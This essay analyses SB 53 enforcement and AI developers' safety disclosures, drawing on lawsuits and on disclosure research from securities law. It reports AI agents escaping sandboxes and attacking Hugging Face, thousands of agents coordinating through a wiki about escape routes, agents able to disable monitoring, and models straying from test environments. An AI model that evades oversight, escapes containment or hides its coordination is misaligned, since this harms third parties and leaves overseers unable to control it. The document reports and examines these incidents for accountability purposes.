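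Breaking a framework and misdescribing compliance with it are separate violations of SB 53. The accusation that OpenAI broke its framework is the stronger one. If the ordinary reading of the policy required the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief in another reading would not excuse it, because the good-faith exemption covers only statements. The accusation that OpenAI misled people is weaker, because it told readers what its monitoring could not do and how it interpreted its own rule, although those disclosures are also evidence for the first accusation. Someone who read only the introduction might have got the wrong impression, but a court would probably consider the whole card.

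The state would also have to show that the Preparedness Framework was legally binding. The Midas Project assumed it was, but in May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework and named that document as its SB 53 framework. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

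The attack on Hugging Face in July revived the argument. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models behind the attack had worked on their own for days. This makes it much harder for OpenAI to claim that its later models lack long-range autonomy, but it doesn't prove OpenAI wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, because the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model.

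Several experts also told Nolan that the models seemed to have reached the higher level, "Critical". OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified suitable safeguards. Johnston agreed with the experts but saw room for dispute, because one route to Critical requires a model to exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the level and said it would publish a technical report.

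### The missing risk levels

In September, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its newer framework as well. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays a report by Fortune, the group found none of the framework's risk levels in the system cards of a GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have assigned each model a level from one to three in each category the framework covers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

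OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it published its results in system cards and had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework, which remained the basis of its approach. It said the newer document explains how those practices fit legal requirements.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives the company discretion over its use of risk tiers, which it promises to use in estimating risks "where appropriate and practicable". The framework lists no tiers for manipulation and calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". OpenAI promises to review the tiers in each category before accepting the remaining risk, but the chapter on risk assessment contains no promise to publish them. Any duty to do so would have to come from the chapter on model reporting, or from SB 53's requirement to summarise the results of catastrophic-risk assessments. If OpenAI concluded that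 Astra was in a particular tier for loss of control, that conclusion would presumably count as a result.

Readers can infer some of the missing information. The framework's second cyber tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of High almost word for word, and the third closely matches Critical. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber risk, so it presumably belongs in the third tier. Readers had the most reason to ask about loss of control, since OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test two months earlier. But they can't infer Astra's tier for that risk in the same way because, as the Midas Project noted, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess it separately.

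The Midas Project also complained that the public cannot tell whether Astra has the safeguards its level requires. Publishing the level would only partly solve this, because the framework's section on safety mitigations does not list what each level requires. OpenAI promises there to tailor safeguards to a model's capability "as appropriate".

The Attorney General could settle much of the dispute by asking whether OpenAI's staff recorded tiers for the three models. If they didn't, OpenAI may have broken its framework, and its assurance that it complied might also have been misleading, unless OpenAI gave it honestly and reasonably. If they did, the remaining issue is whether OpenAI should have published the tiers.

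### Google's answer about Deep Think

The Midas Project has accused other developers too, and its complaint about Google comes closest to alleging a simple falsehood. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3, which scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance, so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any.

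According to Gallagher, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

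If that is right, Google's first answer was false and might have broken SB 53. But the inference rests on timing and test scores. The state would need Google's internal records to confirm it, and would also have to connect the answer to catastrophic risk.

Gallagher also gives an example from Elon Musk's company xAI that does not rely on such an inference. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. The company argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, so the law could not have penalised the release.

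### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

In the most important case, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit concerns the July attack, which involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. Bonta accuses OpenAI of endangering the public and misleading it.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI made several misleading assurances. The company allegedly told the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, that its monitoring was robust, and that its test environments, or sandboxes, were secure enough to stop models from escaping and causing damage. The complaint's opening paragraphs paraphrase these assurances without quoting or dating them, and the state will have to prove exactly what OpenAI promised.

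The wording matters. In the security chapter of its Frontier Governance Framework, for example, OpenAI states that its "environments are continuously monitored". A member of the public could easily take that to include test environments. OpenAI could reply that the chapter is mainly about protecting models and data from intruders, and contains no promise about agents trying to escape.

#### The evidence

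In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, complaining that the company had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated" environment was actually secure or isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The clearest evidence for this complaint is that the agents escaped. The escape proves that the sandbox had a flaw, but not that OpenAI misled anyone, since the company might have had good reason to think the sandbox was secure.

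California therefore relies heavily on what OpenAI knew or should have noticed. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, that admission is probably the most damaging evidence so far.

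In its defense, OpenAI can cite at least the GPT-5.3-Codex card, where it disclosed five months before the attack that its internal monitoring worked after the fact and could not prevent harm. But that passage, on page 29, was about staff using a coding model, not about tests of models with their safeguards removed. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can argue that OpenAI's general assurances were likely to mislead ordinary people who never saw the qualification.

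"Constant oversight" is also ambiguous. METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), a report for the news site CyberScoop. OpenAI could describe continuous monitoring by software as constant oversight, but many readers would probably imagine people who could step in.

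#### How the evidence came to light

OpenAI did not discover the attack on its own. California alleges that the company learned of it days later from Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, says the delay was a week and that Hugging Face had by then disclosed the attack publicly and reported it to law enforcement.

According to Capital, researchers revealed in early September that thousands of OpenAI agents had been communicating through an old German wiki. The agents had posted about 18,000 messages in six weeks, some about ways out of their sandboxes. In a letter dated 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained that the agents' activity was more extensive than OpenAI had disclosed. OpenAI also began to disclose other incidents voluntarily, and California used those disclosures in its complaint.

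During the state's investigation, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. NPR notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The total also depends on what OpenAI counts as losing control. A single case might be one agent briefly reaching a blocked website or hundreds of agents breaking into a company.

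The state says it has received few details about those cases. Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), though IBTimes UK dates it to October. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also accuses the company of refusing to describe every incident it knew about and of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

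If this account is accurate, the state's top prosecutor subpoenaed OpenAI and received a total but not the records needed to assess it. The lawsuit should help, because the state can now question OpenAI's employees under oath and ask a judge to order the company to hand over documents.

#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that it had "engaged—and will continue to engage—constructively" with the Attorney General's office. He also said that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, so his point about the risk is fair. But it is a weaker answer to the charge of deception, which depends on what each company told the public.

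Pusateri also told the Associated Press that since the attack, OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. These steps came after July, so they don't show whether the earlier assurances were accurate. No court had ruled on any of the claims when IBTimes UK described the case.

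OpenAI has since made more specific promises. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes "universal monitoring" of everything that Astra and similar models do during internal development and use. A claim of "universal" monitoring is much easier to test than a claim that uses the word "robust". OpenAI's October disclosure that some internal agents could disable monitoring doesn't prove the claim false, because those agents might have run on other models or at an earlier time.

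### Why the state used an older law

SB 53 doesn't appear on the complaint's title page or in its opening paragraphs, and IBTimes UK describes only two claims, one under the Unfair Competition Law and one under public nuisance law. SB 53 could still enter the case as the basis for alleging an "unlawful" business practice.

Bonta's reasons for using the older laws can only be inferred, but SB 53 would have fit the case poorly. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, in case they break through another organisation's security. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI made the request about a month after it learned of the attack. The request suggests that OpenAI didn't think the law already required such monitoring, though the company had an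 obvious interest in that reading.

SB 53's ban on false statements might have suited California's case better than the law's other rules, because an assurance that dangerous models cannot escape is arguably a statement about managing catastrophic risk. But the state would have had to prove a danger large enough to meet SB 53's definition of that risk, and OpenAI could have invoked the good-faith exemption. The Unfair Competition Law avoids both problems and also covers statements made before 2026, subject to a four-year time limit. The earlier statements matter because California alleges that OpenAI gave its assurances repeatedly while it had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

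The older laws also allow remedies beyond SB 53's financial penalty. California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

California's public nuisance claim does not depend on any statement by OpenAI. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens the public and that this harm outweighs the testing's social value. It could win on that claim even if the court found all of OpenAI's assurances accurate, so a victory would not necessarily mean that OpenAI had made misleading statements.

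### What $2,500 per violation could add up to

According to IBTimes UK, California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. With two named defendants, that makes $5,000 per violation. If the court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be at most $400,000, less than half the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

For deceptive statements, however, courts can count how many times a company communicated them. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under the Unfair Competition Law and a related advertising law. The penalty was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations, a count based largely on how many brochures and other materials the company had distributed. To reach the same sum under SB 53, the state would need at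 least 302 violations at the full $1 million.

A company knows roughly how many brochures it printed, but OpenAI's safety assurances are harder to count because a web page can have a million visitors who never read the relevant sentence. The maximum penalty for the two defendants would be $500 million if the court counted 100,000 Californians who had read a misleading assurance, but $100,000 if it counted 20 separate posts. Judges also consider how serious the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford, so the actual penalty could be far below the maximum.

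### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI five months before California did, mainly over harm to individual users. PPC Land (2026) reports that the complaint, filed on 1 June 2026, makes ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. It is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, which SB 53 would not allow. If that claim succeeds, executives will have more reason to check what their companies say.

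Fortune (2026) reported that Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users about ChatGPT's dangers. Florida had already opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT contributed to a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). SB 53's ban would cover little of this, because the allegations do not concern catastrophic risk.

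In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General claims personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements but makes its other allegations only on "information and belief". California alleges all its facts on that basis. This is ordinary legal wording, but it describes the prosecutors' position well. They can read a company's public statements, but until they see its internal records, they must largely guess what it knew.

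By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on users, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI responded in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would continue to improve it. Florida's allegations remain unproven.

### Federal actions over false AI claims

Federal agencies have penalised false claims about AI for longer, but those claims were usually about what a product can do. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the general ban on deceptive business practices. Most of the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

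| Company | Agency and year | Claim at issue | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | SEC, 2024 | It used clients' data and machine learning to choose investments | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | SEC, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 |
| Presto Automation | SEC, 2025 | Its drive-through system removed the need for staff to take orders | None |
| DoNotPay | FTC, 2025 | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | $193,000 |
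| accessiBe | FTC, 2025 | Its software could make any website meet accessibility standards | $1 million |
| Workado | FTC, 2025 | Its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate | None |

These sums would matter little to a frontier developer. They are small partly because most of the companies were small, and partly because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also took away the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money through the courts. The usual result is an order not to repeat the claim, with fines if the company breaks the order.

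The Workado case shows that a claim about a product is much easier to disprove when outsiders can test the product. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found the detector to be 53% accurate on general text, not much better than chance. Outsiders could not see that Delphia's claim was false, but SEC examiners can inspect investment advisers. When they inspected Delphia in 2021, the company told them that it had not used its clients' data or built an algorithm to do so. SB 53 gives California no comparable programme of routine inspections.

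The FTC also began an inquiry into AI developers in 2026. Such an inquiry gathers information and can end without any charges.

### Who exposed the problems

Frontier developers have faced five main disputes since SB 53 took effect: two between the Midas Project and OpenAI, one over Google's Deep Think, and the California and Florida lawsuits. In two of them, an outside victim or the developer's own later disclosure revealed the alleged problem. Hugging Face exposed the July attack, and OpenAI's later reports added to the evidence. Google's release of a new model a week after Deep Think raised doubts about the company's earlier answer. Florida's suit might be a third, since it followed an investigation into a shooting.

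The Midas Project needed only a careful reading of documents OpenAI had already published to make its two complaints against the company. Such a reading can show that a company has visibly departed from its own rules, but not that it has consistently reported a false test result. None of the five disputes began with a regulator inspecting a developer's records, and none is about a precise internal figure such as Anthropic's "fewer than 0.01%" of monitored completions.

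California does not appear to have won an SB 53 penalty against any developer as of early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. The state has focused on a case under a law that already applied when system cards were voluntary.

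## Whether legal risk produces accuracy, silence or boilerplate

AI developers have faced too few lawsuits to show how legal risk changes what they write. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have faced thousands, and accounting researchers have studied their responses for decades. Most of this research concerns earnings forecasts, in which managers publicly estimate future profits, and risk factors, the warnings in annual reports about what could go wrong.

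Both resemble the safety chapters of a system card. Managers know more than their readers and often have reasons to sound optimistic, and investors may sue if a statement proves wrong. The main difference is that investors can check a profit forecast within months, when the company publishes its results. Hardly anybody outside a developer can check how often its model sabotaged an internal test, so fear of exposure is probably weaker for developers than for the companies in these studies.

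### The safe harbour for forecasts

In 1995, the US Congress worried that lawsuits were discouraging managers from publishing forecasts, so it passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act. The Act created a safe harbour, which is legal protection for anyone who meets certain conditions. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) describes those conditions. A company must identify its statement as forward-looking and accompany it with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the actual result differ. Courts let companies put the warnings in their annual reports and refer to them in a press release or a call with investors. A company can be protected even if its warnings didn't name the particular risk that made its forecast wrong.

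Suppose a chipmaker forecasts a profit of $2 a share and warns that one customer accounts for a third of its sales. The customer leaves, profit comes in at $1, and shareholders sue. If the warning was adequate, a judge will typically dismiss the claim early, without asking what the managers knew. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2018), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, note that without such a warning the company has only weaker protection. The court may then examine the managers' state of mind, and the company may have to hand over internal documents at great expense.

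The congressional report that accompanied the Act says "boilerplate warnings will not suffice" for this protection, and judges have rejected warnings that stayed the same while the risks changed or that were too cryptic for an average investor to understand.

SB 53 has no equivalent safe harbour. Its good-faith exemption depends on what the developer believed and whether that belief was reasonable, and the 1995 Act's safe harbour lets a court skip both questions. A developer that lists the weaknesses of its tests gets no automatic protection under SB 53, although the list would help it argue that its conclusion was reasonable. Companies that explain their uncertainty therefore get more protection under the 1995 Act than under California's law.

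### How much companies say

*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer and drug companies before and after the Act. More of them issued forecasts afterwards, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies that had been more likely to face a lawsuit, which suggests that the Act caused at least part of it, since a general trend towards forecasting would not obviously have affected those companies most.

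Forecast errors did not change significantly under the safe harbour, though critics had expected it to encourage rosy predictions. In a press release on an earlier draft, which covered 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996, Buell (1998) reports that managers mainly issued more good news about the distant future and more bad news about the near future. Some also gave narrower ranges. These results don't settle the matter alone, because they cover only two years and technology companies had plenty of good news to share in 1996.

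Companies become more guarded after being sued over their disclosures. Rogers and Van Buskirk's *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (2008) examines 827 class actions over disclosure, filed between 1996 and 2005. After a lawsuit, the companies were less likely to issue a forecast or hold a conference call about earnings. Their remaining forecasts covered shorter periods, contained numbers less often, and gave wider ranges when they did. Investors were more surprised by the actual results. The managers' forecasts were about as accurate as before the trouble began, so they had not become worse at forecasting.

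Rogers and Van Buskirk concluded that managers of sued companies believe disclosure makes a lawsuit more likely, according to Lowry (2009) in *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*. That is plausible, but a lawsuit usually follows a bad surprise, and a manager who has just had one might stop making predictions even if nobody sued. Rogers and Van Buskirk allowed for changes of chief executive and general trends in disclosure, which helps with this problem but can't remove it.

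Researchers can better estimate the effect of legal risk when a law changes that risk for only some companies. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states made it harder to bring derivative lawsuits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf. Shareholders in those states first had to ask the board to sue. Boards usually refuse, since most of their members tend to be among the accused. Derivative lawsuits fell by about a third.

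Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, compared companies incorporated in these states with companies elsewhere. After the change, their main measure of forecast frequency rose by 12%, or about 29% more forecasts for an average company. The section of the annual report where managers discuss the year's results grew by 6.7%, and voluntary announcements to the regulator rose by 7.8%. The increases began in the year each law took effect. Good and bad news increased alike, so managers weren't just using their new protection to publicize good news. The weak point is that the forecast data start in 1998, when only five states had yet to change their laws, so the forecasting result relies on those five.

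*Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, by Houston, Lin and colleagues, found that companies disclosed less when legal risk fell, contrary to the evidence so far. In 1999, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states unexpectedly made securities class actions harder to bring there. Investors now had to plead facts strongly suggesting that managers had been "deliberately reckless", while ordinary recklessness was enough elsewhere. The number of class actions fell by 50% more in the nine states than in the rest of the country.

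The researchers matched 467 companies in these states with 467 similar ones elsewhere, according to the American Accounting Association's press release on the study, *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019). The two groups had forecast about equally often before the ruling, but three years after it, the western companies averaged 2.5 forecasts a year and the others 3.5. The western companies were also about 6% less likely to issue any forecast. The technology crash of 2000, which hit California hard, could have caused some of this gap, but it wouldn't explain why the western companies became more likely to forecast again when the Supreme Court made the standard more uniform in 2007. Nevada companies also forecast less after a 2001 state law reduced their legal risk.

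| Study | Legal event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 1995 Act protects forecasts that carry adequate warnings | More forecasts |
| Rogers and Van Buskirk | Investors sue the company | Fewer, less precise forecasts |
| Bourveau and colleagues | State laws make derivative lawsuits harder | More forecasts, of good and bad news |
| Houston and colleagues | Court ruling makes class actions harder | Fewer forecasts, mostly of bad news |

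These findings conflict less than they seem to, because investors can sue over what a company said or over what it left out. Robinson, Skinner and Wang note that the fear of being sued over a statement that turns out to be wrong gives managers a reason to disclose less, while other legal pressures push them to disclose more, and that which effect dominates depends on the circumstances. The 1995 safe harbour made it safer to speak without making it much safer to stay silent, so companies spoke more. The 1999 ruling protected companies in both cases. Houston and colleagues found that the drop was concentrated in forecasts of bad news, which suggests that western companies had been issuing early warnings partly to avoid lawsuits over hiding problems.

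Evidence from derivative lawsuits is harder to interpret, because these suits can concern almost any misconduct by managers. Bourveau and colleagues found that when the suits were restricted, disclosure rose most at companies that had been likely targets and at those in unpredictable businesses, where an honest forecast is most likely to be wrong. It also rose where no large investor was watching the managers closely. Shareholders who could no longer sue may have demanded more information instead.

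The effect of legal risk on AI developers' disclosures therefore depends heavily on whether the law penalizes silence. SB 53 does so only for required subjects, so the studies suggest that developers would first stop publishing the figures they volunteer.

### Whether the statements become more accurate

The case for penalties depends on whether they improve accuracy, and the securities research gives little support to either side. Johnson and colleagues saw no significant change in forecast errors when legal risk fell, and Rogers and Van Buskirk saw none after companies were sued. Bourveau and colleagues found that forecasts became more precise and accounts slightly more reliable when derivative lawsuits became harder to bring. Dong and Zhang (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure*, studied companies in the same western states as Houston and colleagues and found that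 the quantity and quality of disclosure both rose and fell with legal risk.

Accuracy is also hard to interpret when companies choose what to publish. A company worried about liability will probably drop the forecasts it is least sure of. The remaining forecasts should then look more accurate, even if managers take no more care than before. If a developer responded to SB 53 by deleting the ten most doubtful claims from its safety disclosure, the disclosure's average accuracy would improve, but readers would know less.

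### How companies word their warnings

Risk factors were mostly voluntary until 2005, though including them helped companies secure the safe harbour. The SEC then made them compulsory for most listed companies, a fairly close parallel to what SB 53 did to system cards. Nelson and Pritchard used the change to compare 181 companies with a high risk of a securities lawsuit and 112 with a low risk from 1996 to 2010.

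They measured length, readability, and how much each company copied from its previous report. To measure copying, they split each text into overlapping three-word sequences and divided the number of sequences found in both years' texts by the number found in either, so identical texts score 1. For example, "our model may cause serious harm" and "our model may cause financial harm" each contain four sequences. They share two of the six distinct sequences, so they score 2/6, or 0.33.

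In the voluntary years, the high-risk companies wrote longer and more readable warnings and copied less. Their median length rose from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010, while the low-risk companies' median never passed 600 words before the rule. The high-risk companies still copied a great deal, with a median copying score of about 0.61, compared with 0.77 for the low-risk group and typically 0.01 for texts by two different companies.

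The rule mainly changed the warnings of companies that had little to fear from lawsuits. These warnings suddenly became much longer and also easier to read, though they were still typically less than half as long as those of the high-risk group. Copying dropped in 2005 because these companies had to write new text, but it soon returned to its old level.

Longer warnings could be padding, so Nelson and Pritchard also tested whether they were informative to investors. Before 2005, high-risk companies that wrote more than their other characteristics would predict tended to have more volatile share prices over the next year, so their warnings contained some information about risk. Low-risk companies' warnings showed no such pattern until they became compulsory, after which the two groups no longer differed significantly. A duty to publish seems to improve disclosure most among companies that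 are unlikely to be sued. AI developers are arguably in that position when they write about bioweapons, since few readers of those disclosures have lost money or could bring a case.

These results suggest that legal risk improves the quality of warnings, at least when the law rewards meaningful ones. Cazier and colleagues studied which warnings judges and regulators reward. They read more than 500 court opinions and then analysed 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which a judge had ruled on a company's warnings. Judges were less likely to find longer and less specific warnings inadequate. They most often faulted warnings for leaving out an important risk, and a specific warning covers fewer risks.

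One judge supported a ruling for Motorola by noting that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another court approved a company's warning because it was "virtually identical" to language that a higher court had already accepted. That ruling gives lawyers a reason to copy the same language.

SEC staff can write to a company when they find its disclosures deficient. In a study of 33,725 annual reports, Cazier and colleagues found that the staff had written about the risk factors in roughly 5%. Companies that used their industry's standard phrases in their warnings were less likely to get a letter. Yet in a sample of 200 letters, the most common complaint was that a warning was not specific enough. The staff seem to pick out reports that look unusual and then ask for more detail. They also asked companies 57 times to add a risk factor and only 7 times to remove one, which helps explain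 why the warnings keep growing.

Neither result proves that boilerplate protects companies. Cazier and colleagues could study only cases that reached a ruling, so the court results can't show whether vague warnings prevent lawsuits. Companies that use standard phrases may also be more ordinary.

Courts could still favour generic warnings even though companies at high risk of lawsuits copied less, because a company can rewrite its warnings every year without naming a single customer, product or number. Nelson and Pritchard measured whether the text was new, while Cazier and colleagues measured whether it was specific or looked like other companies' warnings. A careful lawyer might well write a long warning that changes every year but stays general.

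Studies disagree about how legal risk affects readability. *Shareholder Litigation Risk and Readability of Corporate Financial Disclosures* (Ganguly, Ganguly and colleagues, 2019) found that western companies' financial disclosures became easier to read after the 1999 ruling reduced their legal risk. Nelson and Pritchard found that companies with higher risk wrote more readable warnings. The ruling is a better test of cause and effect than a comparison between companies that differ in many ways, although that test covers more than the warnings. The evidence leans towards legal risk making documents harder to read.

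Boilerplate may also be a sign that a company hasn't done the work needed for a specific disclosure. *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* (2019) examines why companies selling shares to the public for the first time use standard wording even though it can cost them money and attract lawsuits. The explanation that best fits its data is that boilerplate replaces the effort of producing information. A company willing to risk those losses and lawsuits can use it to hide something sensitive or cut its investigation short. Likewise, if a system card describes a developer's testing as "rigorous" without naming the tests, a lawyer might have been cautious, or the developer might have run very few tests.

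### System cards before and after January 2026

No published study appears to have isolated SB 53's effect on system cards. Houston and colleagues could match 467 companies with 467 others, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, and nearly all of them want customers in California. A card may also discuss cyberattacks at greater length in 2026 than in 2025 because the model is better at carrying them out.

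The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities published it in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it gives a rough baseline. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The researchers had added several companies and changed some of their criteria, and the new criteria may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. All three are American companies under the same general laws on deception, so differences in legal risk probably explain little of that gap.

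Even a sharp rise in scores in later editions would be hard to attribute to California's SB 53. The index also includes many subjects that the law does not cover, and it mostly counts what companies disclose, so a false disclosure can earn the same point as a true one.

A more promising study would compare chapters that SB 53's ban covers, such as the one on weapons, with chapters of the same card that it doesn't, such as the one on office work. If the weapons chapters became vaguer after January 2026 while the others did not, the law would be a likely cause, since the same company wrote both about the same model. Researchers could use the three-word method from Nelson and Pritchard and the count of names and numbers from Cazier and colleagues. The sample would be small, but the cards are public, so the work could start now.

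### Two rulebooks from one company

OpenAI has two documents on the same subject, which allow an unusually direct comparison. It wrote the Preparedness Framework voluntarily, and it named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53.

The two documents set almost the same cyber danger thresholds, but the legally required one omits most of the commitments that the other attaches to reaching them.

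OpenAI's newer document is vaguer than the older one in some ways, but it covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate categories, which match two of the four risks named in the EU's code of practice. It therefore includes information about escaping agents that the older document left out. OpenAI may have written it in general terms to suit several legal systems.

Still, the pattern is what one would expect from the law's incentives. Good faith doesn't excuse a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a firm promise in the framework is one of the riskiest statements it can make. Reporting a test result in a system card is safer, because the law exempts honest and reasonable mistakes about it.

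Securities law has roughly the opposite effect to SB 53. According to a LexBlog post on environmental disclosure, companies seem to see a high litigation risk in publishing past emissions and a low one in publishing future targets. A target can qualify for the safe harbour for forecasts, but a figure for last year's emissions can't. If AI developers respond to incentives in the same way, SB 53 should produce vague frameworks and fairly specific cards.

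Anthropic's September 2026 card fits the second half of that prediction. A much shorter summary of the weapons assessment, without the virology scores and the experts' ratings, would probably have satisfied the law. But one company's card and another's framework are only two examples, and Anthropic was publishing long cards before the law required anything.

### Training data and annual reports

The clearest boilerplate in system cards predates SB 53. OpenAI's 2025 cards for o3 and GPT-5 describe the training data in nearly identical sentences. Both mention public information from the internet, material from partners, and contributions from users and human trainers, a description that would fit almost any large language model. Competition probably explains part of this, since a good dataset is valuable. Developers were also fighting copyright lawsuits over their training data, and any source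 they named could have helped a plaintiff. The Transparency Index also found that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

Since January 2026, another California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover a dozen subjects, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, when the developer collected them, and whether it used synthetic data. That is much more than the sentence in OpenAI's cards, but the law requires only a "high-level summary" and lets a developer give the number of data points in general ranges. A developer could cover every subject and still leave a reader unable to tell whether a particular newspaper archive was in the data. xAI nonetheless sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that it would expose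 trade secrets.

This suggests that a list of required subjects can get companies to address those subjects but still leave them free to be vague. New York's rule that frameworks must explain each topic "in detail" goes a bit further, though judges will have to decide how much detail is enough. If they decide by comparing a few developers' documents with one another, as the SEC's staff seem to do with risk factors, the documents may grow more alike.

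Securities lawyers have worked for years on how annual reports describe AI risk, and the result can be boilerplate. In its report for 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, warned that unintended consequences of its AI tools could harm human rights, privacy or employment and lead to lawsuits. The warning is true, but it would apply equally to any large AI company. Google's 2025 model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more specific, reporting that the model had reached an alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. The annual report might be enough for an investor worried about lawsuits, but someone trying to judge Gemini would learn almost nothing from it.

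System cards could come to read like risk factors if the main purpose of a safety chapter became protecting the company in court. One advantage they have over risk factors is that SB 53 doesn't reward a developer for listing every conceivable danger. An AI company also won't get the 1995 safe harbour for forecasts in its initial public offering, because the Act excludes such offerings.

### Why cards still report embarrassing failures

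Developers keep publishing disclosures that must worry their lawyers, which is the strongest evidence against the concern that legal risk produces boilerplate. OpenAI admitted gaps in its testing and monitoring in the GPT-5.3-Codex card, and Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 had strayed outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios.

Fear of being sued for silence may be one reason developers disclose weaknesses. A developer that knew about a dangerous behaviour and released the model without mentioning it would look bad in court if the behaviour later hurt someone. The companies in Houston and colleagues' study seemed to disclose bad news early to protect themselves. Publishing a weakness also makes it harder to call the rest of the card misleading, much as a meaningful warning protects a forecast.

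Some failures would probably become public even if the developer didn't disclose them, because thousands of customers use a released model. A developer would rather describe an odd behaviour itself than have the news report it first. This preference is a better explanation for candour about behaviour that users can see than for candour about internal logs.

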